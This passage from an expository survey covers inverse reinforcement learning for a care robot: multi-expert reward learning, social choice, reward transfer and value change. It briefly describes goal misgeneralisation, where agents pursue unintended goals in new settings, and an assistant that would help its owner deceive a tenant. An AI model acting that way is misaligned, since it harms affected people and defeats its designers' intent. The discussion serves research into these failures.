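Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, showed that a learner can often sort recordings even without names. They assume that each recording comes from one of at most *K* reward functions, which they call intentions. The learner starts with *K* random reward functions and a guess at how common each one is. It then alternates between two steps:

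1. For each recording *i* and each intention *j*, it calculates the probability that the recording came from that intention. This is proportional to ρⱼ × Π πⱼ(a | s), where ρⱼ is how common the intention is and the product runs over the probabilities of all the recorded actions under it.
2. It runs IRL once for each intention, counting each recording in proportion to the probability that it belongs there. It also updates ρⱼ.

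In one test, two simulated experts crossed a small grid with puddles. One always avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. From 12 unlabelled paths, the learner recovered both ways of behaving. It was allowed to sort the paths into five groups, and the three extra groups were duplicates. Some paths remained ambiguous, since the expert who ignored puddles could miss them all by chance.

The other test used a simulated motorway. A person imitated four kinds of driver, including a safe one and one who hit every car but stayed on the road. The learner then saw a "student" driver, who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. It had to drive as the student would want. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that sorting the recordings worked better than pooling them or using only the student's latest one. In a version of this experiment in Vroman's thesis, the learned driving fell short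 of the student's own by 0.32 with the best sorting method and by 1.45 with pooling. But the result depended heavily on the IRL algorithm inside the sorting procedure, and with four of the seven algorithms, sorting did slightly worse than pooling.

Somebody also has to choose the number of groups, unless the method estimates it from the data, as Choi and Kim's does with a statistical model called a Dirichlet process.

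Once Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' learner has its groups, it observes the current demonstrator, calculates the probability that they belong to each group, and averages the groups' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. On the ward, what a family is told would therefore depend on which nurse is on duty. Before observing the nurse, the robot assigns a 70% probability to their favouring telling families, and the averaged reward for telling is about +1.8. After the robot observes the nurse say nothing once, it assigns a 98% probability to their opposing telling, and the reward falls to about −4.4. The average is a guess about which view this nurse holds, and the method does not try to find a compromise between the nurses.

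Sorting people into groups also doesn't show which groups the learner should follow. The drivers who hit other cars on purpose form a group too, and a learner that recognised one of these drivers would help that driver hit other cars.

### Learning from cultural groups

A designer can also sort people into groups in advance. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* grouped participants from the United States as White (190 people) or Latino (110 people) and had them play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks made onion soup in neighbouring kitchens for 60 seconds. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook, a computer program, had to walk further. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups.

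In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers ran maximum-entropy IRL on each group's behaviour separately. The reward function learned from the Latino participants gave a higher value to an onion on the bridge than the one learned from the White participants. It also favoured sharing more strongly in six kitchens with new layouts.

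This is good evidence that IRL can learn a difference between groups from real people's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the result represents the members of either group. The standard deviations were 0.28 onions per soup among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, so sharing varied much more within each group than between the two averages. Ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. The researchers also pooled each group's recordings, one for each onion delivered, so players who delivered more onions had more influence on what the machine learned.

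The researchers chose which groups to compare and could have compared others. They report that men shared more than women in the first round, and that this effect was about twice the size of the one between the ethnic groups. The same data could have been used to train one machine on men and another on women. The timing also mattered. Participants who received onions from the other cook in the second round shared more in the third, so a learner trained on the third round would have inferred more generous values from the same people.

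### One reward function for each expert

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep the experts separate and then ask someone how to combine them. Their method first runs IRL on each expert's labelled demonstrations. It then adds up the resulting reward functions, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

To find the weights, the program repeatedly shows a person two runs of the robot, and the person picks the better one. The program selects pairs for which either choice would rule out many of the remaining combinations of weights, and it trains the robot between comparisons.

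In their simpler test, a robot in a burning building could fight the fire or escort six lost people to safety. The researchers wrote the reward for fighting the fire, and MORAL learned the reward for helping people from 50 simulated demonstrations. After 25 questions, the robot saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. After 1,000 questions, a robot trained with a standard method that learns everything from comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The comparison somewhat favors MORAL, which also had the demonstrations and the ready-made reward for firefighting.

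The larger test included conflicting goals. A robot had 50 steps to deliver parcels, and one expert had shown it how to help people while the other had shown it how to clean floors. Both experts avoided breaking vases. With 25 questions, the program could produce robots that matched many priorities among the three tasks. When the researchers used only the two experts' rewards and answered the questions to favour broken vases, the robot still learned to break fewer of them. Since the weights can't be negative, no answer could turn something that both experts avoided into a goal.

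This protection is valuable, but it works only where the experts agree and are right. Where they disagree, the person who answers the questions decides. If one nurse's reward for telling a family is +4.6 and another's is −4.6, the robot tells the family whenever the first nurse's weight is larger. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert has to determine the final trade-off. In their experiments, this expert was a program with fixed priorities. When they replaced a tenth of its answers with random ones, the match with those priorities became much worse, so a committee that answered inconsistently could be a problem.

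### Describing the values of a society

Two papers from February 2026 try to describe people's moral differences in terms people would recognise. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much someone cares about it. The program first learns a reward function for each value, such as comfort, from comparisons of how well different courses of action serve it. It then applies IRL to one agent's behaviour to infer how much weight that agent gives each value.

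They tested this on simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives whatever the danger). The program learned each value from 10,000 comparisons. It then recovered almost exactly the weights that six firefighters gave the two values, and predicted with more than 99% accuracy which of two courses of action each would prefer.

Simulated drivers on a map based on Shanghai were harder to interpret. The program reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got their values wrong. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also used less fuel, so a driver who cared about fuel would take the same routes as one who cared only about time. Anyone using the inferred weights to describe this driver's moral views would wrongly conclude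 that the driver cared about the environment.

The method assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that this isn't always true, since fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of work. The nurses might also disagree about what a value means. Both groups could say they are acting out of respect for the resident, and no set of weights on "respect" would capture their disagreement.

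The companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to whole populations. Its program sorts agents into groups with similar weights and trains a separate policy for each group. It is designed to match every agent's preferences while keeping the groups few and clearly different. In a second firefighting test, 15 agents had five different sets of weights. The program usually found four groups, and an agent's preferences matched those of its group in 97% of comparisons. In a driving test, 28 agents had 14 different sets of weights. The program found four to six groups and matched 91% of preferences.

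These are good summaries, but the score is an average over agents. If one person in a hundred disagrees with their group on every comparison, the score falls by only 0.01, so giving that person a separate group would barely raise it. This matters for moral views because small minorities are often the people who most need protection.

Neither paper has to settle the final trade-off, because the first paper's program describes each agent and the second's gives each group its own policy. This works when each group can have its own machine, as with route planners. It doesn't solve the ward's problem, because the robot must either tell a particular family or not.

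### Rules for combining views

Social choice theory studies rules for making collective decisions. Its results suggest that no rule for combining the nurses' views is neutral, so somebody has to choose one and defend it. Under majority rule, every family would be told. A lottery would give each view a chance in proportion to its support, but two families in the same position could be treated differently.

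Adding up everyone's reward functions takes account of how strongly people feel only if the functions share a common scale. Behaviour usually leaves that scale open, unless one assumes that all the supervisors are equally reliable. Suppose 70 nurses each value telling the family at +1. If the other 30 each value it at −2, the total is +10 and the robot tells the family. If they value it at −3, the total is −20 and the robot says nothing, even though the 30 nurses behave the same way in both cases.

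MORAL puts experts on a common scale by dividing each expert's reward function by the total reward that an imitation of that expert earns under it. This stops an expert from dominating just because IRL produced large numbers for them. It also removes any real difference in how much the experts care, which may be fair but is a moral choice.

Rankings avoid the problem of scale but create another. Suppose that a nurse can also ask the resident first, and the staff form three equal groups:

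| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | tell the family | ask the resident | say nothing |
| B | ask the resident | say nothing | tell the family |
| C | say nothing | tell the family | ask the resident |

Two thirds of the staff would rather the robot tell the family than ask the resident, two thirds would rather it ask the resident than say nothing, and two thirds would rather it say nothing than tell the family. Whichever option the robot chooses, two thirds of the staff would prefer another.

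The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. Arrow showed that it can't meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
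- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about honesty. If a rule picks one winner from three or more options, any of which could win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their views. Supervisors who disagree also have a reason to mislead a robot that learns from their demonstrations, unlike the human in CIRL, who receives the same reward as the robot. Suppose three nurses think the penalty for an intrusion should be 3, 3 and 9, and the robot uses the average, 5. The third nurse can raise the average to 9 by behaving as if the penalty were 21.

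The theorems don't rule out reasonable collective decisions, and the robot can avoid their limits on some questions. If all the views lie on one scale and everyone prefers values closer to their own, it can use the median. Here the median is 3, and the third nurse can't change it by exaggerating. The drawback is that it would still be 3 if that nurse honestly thought the penalty should be 100. For questions like the three-way choice about the diagnosis, the designer has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and the people affected can reasonably ask which one and why.

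### Fair procedure

Peschl and colleagues acknowledge, citing Gabriel, that technical methods alone can't settle which values a machine should have. Gabriel argues in a 2020 paper that the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to identify the one true morality. One approach the paper considers is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. A third is to combine people's views through voting or another democratic process.

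Behind the veil of ignorance, people considering the question about the diagnosis don't know whether they will be the nurse, the resident or the resident's daughter. They would probably care a good deal about whether the resident had a say, and might well choose the rule "ask the resident, and respect the answer". The machine would be unlikely to learn this rule from the nurses' demonstrations, because residents and relatives weren't among the supervisors, and counting the nurses' views more carefully wouldn't correct that omission.

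A fair procedure still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Rawls thought people behind the veil would give priority to whoever ended up worst off, whereas the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average welfare. People can also disagree about who should take part in a vote. But a procedure lets those who lose see how the decision was made, object to it and try to change it, which nobody can do when a learner has simply averaged unlabelled recordings into a number.

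### Predicting preferences without adopting them

Russell answers the one-supervisor objection by arguing that a machine should learn to predict the preferences of each of the billions of people it might affect, as in the coffee example, rather than adopt anyone's values. A robot that watched a shoplifter would then learn what the shoplifter wants and also know that the shopkeeper wants to be paid.

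This answers part of the objection, because the robot no longer treats its supervisor's behaviour as the standard for everybody and doesn't need to merge the preferences of people who want different things for themselves. If one resident likes their door open at night and another likes theirs closed, the robot can satisfy both.

Predicting each person's views doesn't settle conflicts in which one action affects several people. A robot could predict every nurse's view perfectly, and 70% would still favour telling the family while 30% opposed it. Russell recognises this difficulty in *Human Compatible*, which discusses a theorem by Harsanyi. Suppose a group and its members all choose consistently under uncertainty. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights,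 and someone still has to put different people's utilities on a common scale. A robot therefore needs a rule for combining people's preferences before it can apply Russell's first principle, which is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.

Adding up preferences also treats a moral objection like any other wish. The nurses who say nothing may think that telling the family would wrong the resident even if every colleague and relative preferred it. Russell doesn't claim to teach machines ethics, so this isn't a fault by the theory's own standards, but it means the theory can't be the whole answer for someone who wants a machine to follow moral rules.

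### When one supervisor is enough

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, who co-proposed CIRL, described it as a "one robot one human" model. This model is right for some machines, such as a personal assistant that arranges someone's diary, chooses their music or makes their coffee. The assistant should reflect that person's preferences, however unusual, because the person bears most of the consequences and can correct the machine's mistakes. Replacing their preferences with the average of their neighbours' would be intrusive.

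Even a personal assistant needs limits that its owner doesn't set, because some of its actions affect other people. If the owner wants to mislead a tenant about a deposit, an assistant that has learned the owner's preferences perfectly will help deceive the tenant by writing a convincing letter. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that even with only two people involved, there is a trade-off between how much control the system's designer keeps and how far the system responds to its user.

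One person can also properly decide for others if they have the authority. Hadfield-Menell suggested that a system might learn from a guardian who is responsible for its decisions, much as a child learns morals from a parent. A ward manager could fill this role for the care robot, or answer MORAL's questions, if the home had appointed them and residents could appeal. The manager's view would then count because of their position, and they would have to follow the home's rules themselves. A nurse whom the robot happened to film has no such authority over their colleagues, let alone the residents.

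In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell preferred to think of a machine as working among several overlapping communities with their own norms, since people accept different conduct at work, at home and around children. A nursing home is a workplace for the staff and a home for the residents. The robot could take its general rule about knocking from a policy that staff, residents and families have agreed on, then learn from each resident how to apply it at their door. If the woman in room 12 is hard of hearing and prefers a flashing light to a knock, the robot should learn that from her alone.

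## Does the learned reward still work when the environment changes?

Suppose the staff, residents and families have agreed on a rule about knocking, a nurse has taught it to the care robot, and the home now moves the robot to another ward. Ng and Russell expected a reward function to transfer better than a policy. How far this holds depends on what is different about the new ward:

- The dynamics may differ. Perhaps an unannounced visitor used to startle people and no longer does.
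- The robot may meet states or features that no demonstration included, such as a resident on a video call.
- Familiar situations may come up in new proportions, as when a robot that learned by day starts to work at night.

The rule stays the same in all three cases. If the home's rule changes, even a perfectly learned reward is out of date.

### A ward where visitors startle nobody

Suppose the nurse's true reward is 1 for knocking and 0 for entering unannounced or delivering medicine, and ignore discounting. On the old ward, anyone who enters unannounced startles the resident. The true reward explains the nurse's behaviour there, but so does another one:

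| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking | 1 | 1 |
| Entering unannounced | 0 | 2 |
| Delivering medicine to a startled resident | 0 | −2 |
| Delivering medicine to a calm resident | 0 | 0 |
| **Old ward:** total for knocking | 1 | 1 |
| **Old ward:** total for entering unannounced | 0 | 0 |
| **New ward:** total for knocking | 1 | 1 |
| **New ward:** total for entering unannounced | 0 | 2 |

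Both reward functions give the same totals on the old ward, so the nurse would behave the same way under either one, and even the lapses would be the same. The learner therefore can't tell the two functions apart, no matter how long it watches.

On the new ward, residents are used to people coming and going, so an unannounced visitor doesn't startle them. Under the learned reward, the robot now gets the 2 for entering and never incurs the −2. It will therefore walk in on everybody without knocking, although knocking still earns more under the true reward.

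The two reward functions differ by potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another. The robot failed on the new ward because the learner had attached the extra 2 to the action instead of its outcome, a startled resident. This made no difference on the old ward, where the action always had the same outcome. Shaping alone wouldn't have caused the failure, because if the 2 had been attached to the outcome, the 2 would have disappeared when residents were no longer startled, and the robot would have knocked.

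### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call a reward function disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all the dynamics being considered. The reward learned on the ward is entangled because it mixes what the nurse values with a fact about the old ward. Fu and colleagues proved that a learner can avoid this by considering only rewards that depend on the current state, as long as the true reward also depends only on the current state and the dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if both can directly follow the same earlier state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

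Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two programs against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's, while the robot's policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator scores a step from state *s* to state *s*′ using

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here *g* is the learned reward, and *h* captures any potential-based shaping. When the environment changes, the designer discards *h* and uses *g* to train a new policy.

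In one test, a simulated agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze by going left around a wall. Fu and colleagues then changed the maze so that the agent had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other methods, including AIRL with a reward that also depended on actions, had learned to favour the old path, which was now a dead end.

In another test, a four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. After retraining on the learned state-only reward, the robot learned to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3. A policy copied from the expert scored −58.8, while retraining on the true reward gave 315.5. The learned reward therefore transferred far better than the copied policy, but the robot scored less than half as much with it as with the true reward.

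A state-only reward can also leave out part of what the expert wants. When a simulated "half-cheetah" learned to run in an unchanged environment, it scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that could also depend on the action.

This restriction suits moral rules poorly, because many of them concern acts. Suppose the only states on the ward are "at the door", "resident calm" and "resident startled". A state-only learner would assign high reward to "resident calm" and low reward to "resident startled". On the new ward, residents stay calm whether or not the robot knocks, so the learned reward would give it no reason to knock.

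The designer can include in the state whether the robot entered with permission. But the new ward then has a state that never occurred on the old one, in which the robot has entered without permission and the resident is calm. The old ward's dynamics don't link this state to the others, and the nurse's demonstrations don't determine its reward.

Later researchers also found that AIRL transferred poorly in some settings. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), those researchers blamed either the condition about linked states, which they thought too idealised, or gaps in the proof that AIRL recovers the right reward. Zhang and colleagues blame the training instead. They replaced the condition with one that is easier to state mathematically, and proved that it almost always holds when there are many states and the transition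 probabilities are random. They recommend one reinforcement learning algorithm for inferring the reward, where stability matters most, and another for retraining in the new environment, where learning from little data matters more.

Better training may well explain part of the difference. But a building's layout isn't random, since a corridor leads only to the rooms along it, and Zhang and colleagues' proof allows only a limited number of such obstacles. They still assume that the true reward depends only on the state.

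### What one environment leaves open

Small errors about the dynamics or the discount factor can mislead a learner. Skalse and Abate proved that a reward learned in a single environment also can't be guaranteed to transfer to a new one if either changes slightly. With the usual behavioural models, the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour in the first environment always include some that rank policies in roughly opposite orders in the new one, even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

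In the care robot's case, let the learned reward for entering unannounced be *x* instead of 2, and let delivering medicine to a startled resident be worth −*x*. On the old ward, the two cancel for every *x*. On a ward where entering startles a fraction *q* of residents, entering is worth

x − qx = (1 − q)x

and the robot prefers it to knocking when *x* is above 1 / (1 − *q*). If entering startles 99% of residents, the robot will knock as long as *x* is below 100 but walk in if it is higher. A learner with no upper limit on *x* therefore has no guarantee on any ward where *q* is below 1.

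*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proved that a reward learned in one environment works approximately in sufficiently similar ones. This result is consistent with Skalse and Abate's because it assumes a limit on how large the rewards can be. If *x* is at most 2, the robot keeps knocking on every ward where entering startles at least half the residents.

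The two results also assume different kinds of reward: Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's depends only on the state and the action, while Skalse and Abate's can also depend on the next state, as in the slippery floor example. An action's average reward can then change with the probabilities of its outcomes. A designer can often avoid this difference by making each outcome that matters, such as "somebody has fallen", a state with its own reward.

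Another way to work with only one environment is to fix some of the rewards in advance. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026), the designer fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If the designer fixed the reward for delivering medicine at 0 whatever the resident's mood, *x* would have to be 0, and the robot would knock on the new ward too. Its good behaviour would then depend partly on the designer's assumption, not just on the nurse's demonstrations.

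Hao and colleagues' main contribution is a method for reducing errors caused by limited data. The usual procedure infers the reward first and then plans with it, so any error in the reward carries over into the plan. Their method solves both problems together and cancels the main effect of one source of error. A comparison of the two procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment matched their theory's predictions. With unlimited data, both procedures give the same answer, so solving the problems together doesn't remove the ambiguity about the reward.

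### When a second environment is enough

Observing the same nurse on a second ward, where visitors startle nobody, can show which reward function is right. For a Boltzmann-rational nurse with β = 1, the probability of knocking there is 73% under the true reward and 27% under the learned one with *x* = 2. About thirty visits would almost certainly reveal the difference.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which two environments are enough. The paper treats the value of each state in each environment as an unknown, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. The experts' behaviour supplies equations that connect them. If these equations determine all but one of the unknowns, which means their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the learner can recover the reward function up to a constant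 added to every reward. That constant never affects anyone's choices.

In a simulated grid with 100 squares, the condition held for two experts when one's moves were random 20% of the time and the other's 40%. It also held for two experts who acted in the same environment but had different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert could be enough if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts.

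They also found an exact test for a less demanding goal, acting well in one particular new environment. The learner can do this without knowing the whole reward function, as long as every reward function that fits the first two environments gives the best policy in the third. This condition holds exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward.

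These tests assume that the learner knows the experts' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that a learner with only a finite set of recordings can pass the rank test and still fail badly. Suppose that entering startles 95% of residents on the second ward. The nurse would then knock on 73.1% of visits under the true reward and 71.1% under the learned one. Unlimited data would still distinguish the two rewards, but the gap would reach twice the typical sampling error only after about 2,000 visits.

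In one example, the two reward functions are exact opposites. An agent moves between a good state and a bad one, but in the first two environments its actions have almost no effect on where it ends up, so its behaviour is nearly random whichever state it prefers. In a third environment it can choose to stay in the good state, but a learner that has inferred the opposite reward will tend to leave.

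Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In each environment, the changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour form a flat space, like a plane through the origin. After watching experts in two environments, the learner is unsure only about changes that lie in both planes, or nearly in both. Adding a constant always lies in both. The angle θ measures how far the planes diverge apart from that shared direction. If each expert is within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the robot's loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

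ε / (c × sin²(θ/2))

where *c* depends on the details of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this limit about 91 times as high.

The three sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate consider one environment and rewards of any size. Rolland and colleagues add a second environment and assume perfect knowledge of the experts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't assume perfect knowledge, but they require the two environments to differ substantially and the learner to explain the behaviour in both very closely.

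The degree of closeness is itself a problem, because *c* can be tiny. If the discount factor is 0.9, the maximum reward is 1 and the weight on keeping choices random is 1, the limit includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that this is a worst case. They tested the idea on a grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. With stronger winds, the angle was larger and the learned reward worked better in two new settings, a grid with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

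### Choosing where to watch

Since watching in a second environment can help so much or so little, it makes sense to choose it carefully. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick from a set of available environments and then request a demonstration there. Their method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the learner takes the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward.
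2. In the active phase, it calculates how much each environment would add to what it knows, and requests the next demonstration in the one that would add most.

They proved that, after the warm-up, the upper limit on the robot's worst loss across the available environments falls roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the limit. The number of available environments affects how long the warm-up takes but not this rate.

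One experiment used 100 random mazes in which the expert wanted to reach one of three goals. A learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The learner that chose often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal, the expert wandered at random, which showed that they didn't prefer any of the other squares. In a care home, the equivalent might be watching a nurse on an empty ward.

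This fivefold reduction came from a version without the warm-up that the proof requires. The two-phase version matched its performance after about 60 demonstrations.

Villin and colleagues also tested how well rewards transferred to 1,000 environments that the learners had not seen. Each learner first received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments. The table gives the largest loss in any of the new environments.

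| Method | Training environments all very different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase choice of environments | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environments taken in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a copied policy. Ng and Russell's claim therefore seems to hold only if the learner has seen the person act under sufficiently varied dynamics. When the environments were all very different, choosing among them made little difference because any of them was informative.

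The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. If the expert doesn't fit the model, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to the mismatch. All the experts in these tests were programs, and the features covered every state and action. A nursing home could easily vary a simulator, or have the robot follow the same nurse on wards with different residents, since it can't rebuild its wards for each training session.

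### Familiar cases in new proportions

If the robot has learned the right reward for every situation, it doesn't matter how often each one comes up. But errors in rare cases matter more when those cases become common. Suppose the robot makes a mistake on 40% of night visits and 0.5% of day visits. If one visit in a hundred is at night, it makes mistakes on about 0.9% of all visits. On a shift where half the visits are at night, the rate rises to about 20%.

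Rolland and colleagues studied changes of this kind in a grid where the wind blows at random from four directions and pushes the agent. They proved that the learner can't recover the full reward function here, however many experts it watches. Nobody in the grid can influence the wind, so adding a bonus for north winds would change neither the behaviour the learner predicts nor the best policy. After watching experts under four different mixtures of wind directions, the learner could still find the best policy for any other mixture.

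The same was true of a simulated firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity. The learner couldn't recover the reward from two experts who faced small shocks, but it could still work out the best investments when the shocks were more than ten times as large.

The remaining ambiguity becomes dangerous if the robot gains control of something nobody could influence before. For example, if the heating on the old ward ran on a fixed timetable, the learned reward could include an arbitrary bonus for cold rooms and still fit the nurse's behaviour. If the robot can adjust the thermostat in the new building, that bonus would reward it for making the residents cold.

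A change in proportions can also mislead an agent that has learned directly from rewards. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents learned to collect keys and open chests in worlds with twice as many chests as keys. Because keys were scarce, picking up every one was a good habit. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half.

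### States and features that nobody demonstrated

The guarantees about new dynamics all assume that the states and actions stay the same. They also need evidence about the parts of the reward that will matter. Hao and colleagues require the recordings from the first environment to cover the situations the robot will face in the second. Villin and colleagues don't require this, but their limit on the loss has an extra term when the new environment is outside the available set. This term covers aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it.

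Their method offers a way to anticipate the problem. An environment's dynamics and the features determine which aspects of the reward can be learned there, regardless of the reward itself. A designer who knows the new ward's dynamics could therefore check in advance whether the robot's training covers the aspects it will need.

Features help the learner extend what it knows to new states. If "entered without permission" has the same weight everywhere, the robot can apply that weight to a room it has never seen. In Rolland and colleagues' investment example, the learner could recover the reward exactly once it knew which three features the reward depended on. The risk is that the list of features omits something the reward depends on.

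Suppose residents on the new ward make video calls, and a robot bringing medicine may appear on screen in front of a resident's relatives or employer. If the robot has no feature for "someone outside the room can see in", it will treat the visit like any other. Its uncertainty estimate won't reflect the missing feature either, because it covers only the weights of the features the robot has.

A missing feature can also lead the learner to put weight on the wrong feature. If the rooms of residents with dementia happen to have blue doors, and the robot can detect blue doors but not dementia, it may infer that people should speak slowly in rooms with blue doors. This rule works only while door color matches which residents have dementia, so it will fail if the home repaints the doors.

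### Learning the wrong goal

Researchers have found the same kind of mistake in agents that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, and call it goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* describes a similar result in mazes where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner.

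*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if the intended goal and another goal differ only outside the training situations, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

In the coin experiment, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. A care robot could therefore fail in two ways. It may infer the wrong reward from the nurse, or it may infer the right reward but learn a policy that pursues the wrong goal outside the ward where it was trained. Replanning or retraining in the new ward would reduce the second risk, as would training on many different wards from the start.

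Designers can sometimes catch the mistake by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study in which an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Before the researchers tried it on layouts where the goal and the lava had moved, they could see from the tree that the agent had learned to solve the original layout but not the general task. This check would be harder for a care robot, because its tree would be much larger and few nurses would have time to read it.

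Predicting such failures from the way an agent was trained would be more useful. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this question using over 100 training procedures and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each. It focuses on agents trained in several stages, because researchers know little about how the order of the stages affects what an agent does in a new environment. A care robot that learned general manners first and one home's habits later would be one such agent.

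### Acting and asking under uncertainty

A robot that retains several possible reward functions can act cautiously when they disagree. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the highest worst-case reward across the reward functions that fit the evidence. Suppose *x*, the learned reward for entering unannounced, could be anything from −2 to 2. On the new ward, knocking has a reward of 1 whatever *x* is, while entering could have a reward as low as −2, so the cautious robot knocks.

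The robot could also ask the nurse whether entering unannounced is all right when it startles nobody. If all values of *x* are equally likely, entering has a one-in-four chance of being better than knocking, and when it is better, the average gain is 0.5. The answer is therefore worth only 0.125 for a single visit, which may not justify interrupting the nurse. But the same answer applies to every later visit. Over 1,000 visits it is worth 125, so the robot should ask once, early on, and remember the answer.

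Caution works well here because knocking is an acceptable default. But if a resident may have collapsed, waiting and going in could each be very bad under some reward function that fits the evidence, and there may be no time to ask. Someone needs to decide beforehand what to do in such cases.

Neither caution nor asking helps with the video call, because every reward function the robot compares ignores the screen. Telling the robot to ask whenever a situation differs from every demonstration could produce too many questions. With 20 yes-or-no features, 10,000 demonstrations cover less than 1% of the possible combinations. If all combinations were equally common, the robot would have to ask on more than 99% of its visits, mostly about differences that don't matter.

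A pretrained language model with access to the robot's camera might do better, since it could notice the call and ask the nurse whether that changes how the robot should enter.

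## What happens when the moral rules change?

Suppose the nurses have always knocked once and gone straight in, and the home now tells them to wait for an answer. The doors and the residents are the same, but the care robot's learned reward is out of date. Standard IRL can't represent this change, because it assumes that one reward function produced all the recordings. CIRL also keeps θ fixed, as does Amin and colleagues' method.

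A learner that assumes a fixed reward has to treat the new behaviour as error. Suppose that on 95% of their visits the nurses follow whichever rule is in force. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers from the old recordings that the reward for going straight in is about 2.94 higher than the reward for waiting. Once it has as many recordings from after the change as from before, each action makes up half of the total. The inferred difference is then zero, which implies that the nurses don't care whether they wait, even though they still follow the current rule on 95% of visits.

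### New rules and new facts

Not every change in behaviour comes from a change in the rules. *Design for value change* (2018) proposed a taxonomy of value change for designers of technology. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, describe five kinds:

- A new value appears, as sustainability did in the design of energy technology.
- A value becomes relevant to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines when studies found that their noise could harm people living nearby.
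- Priorities shift. Car designers used to concentrate on the people inside the car and now give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.
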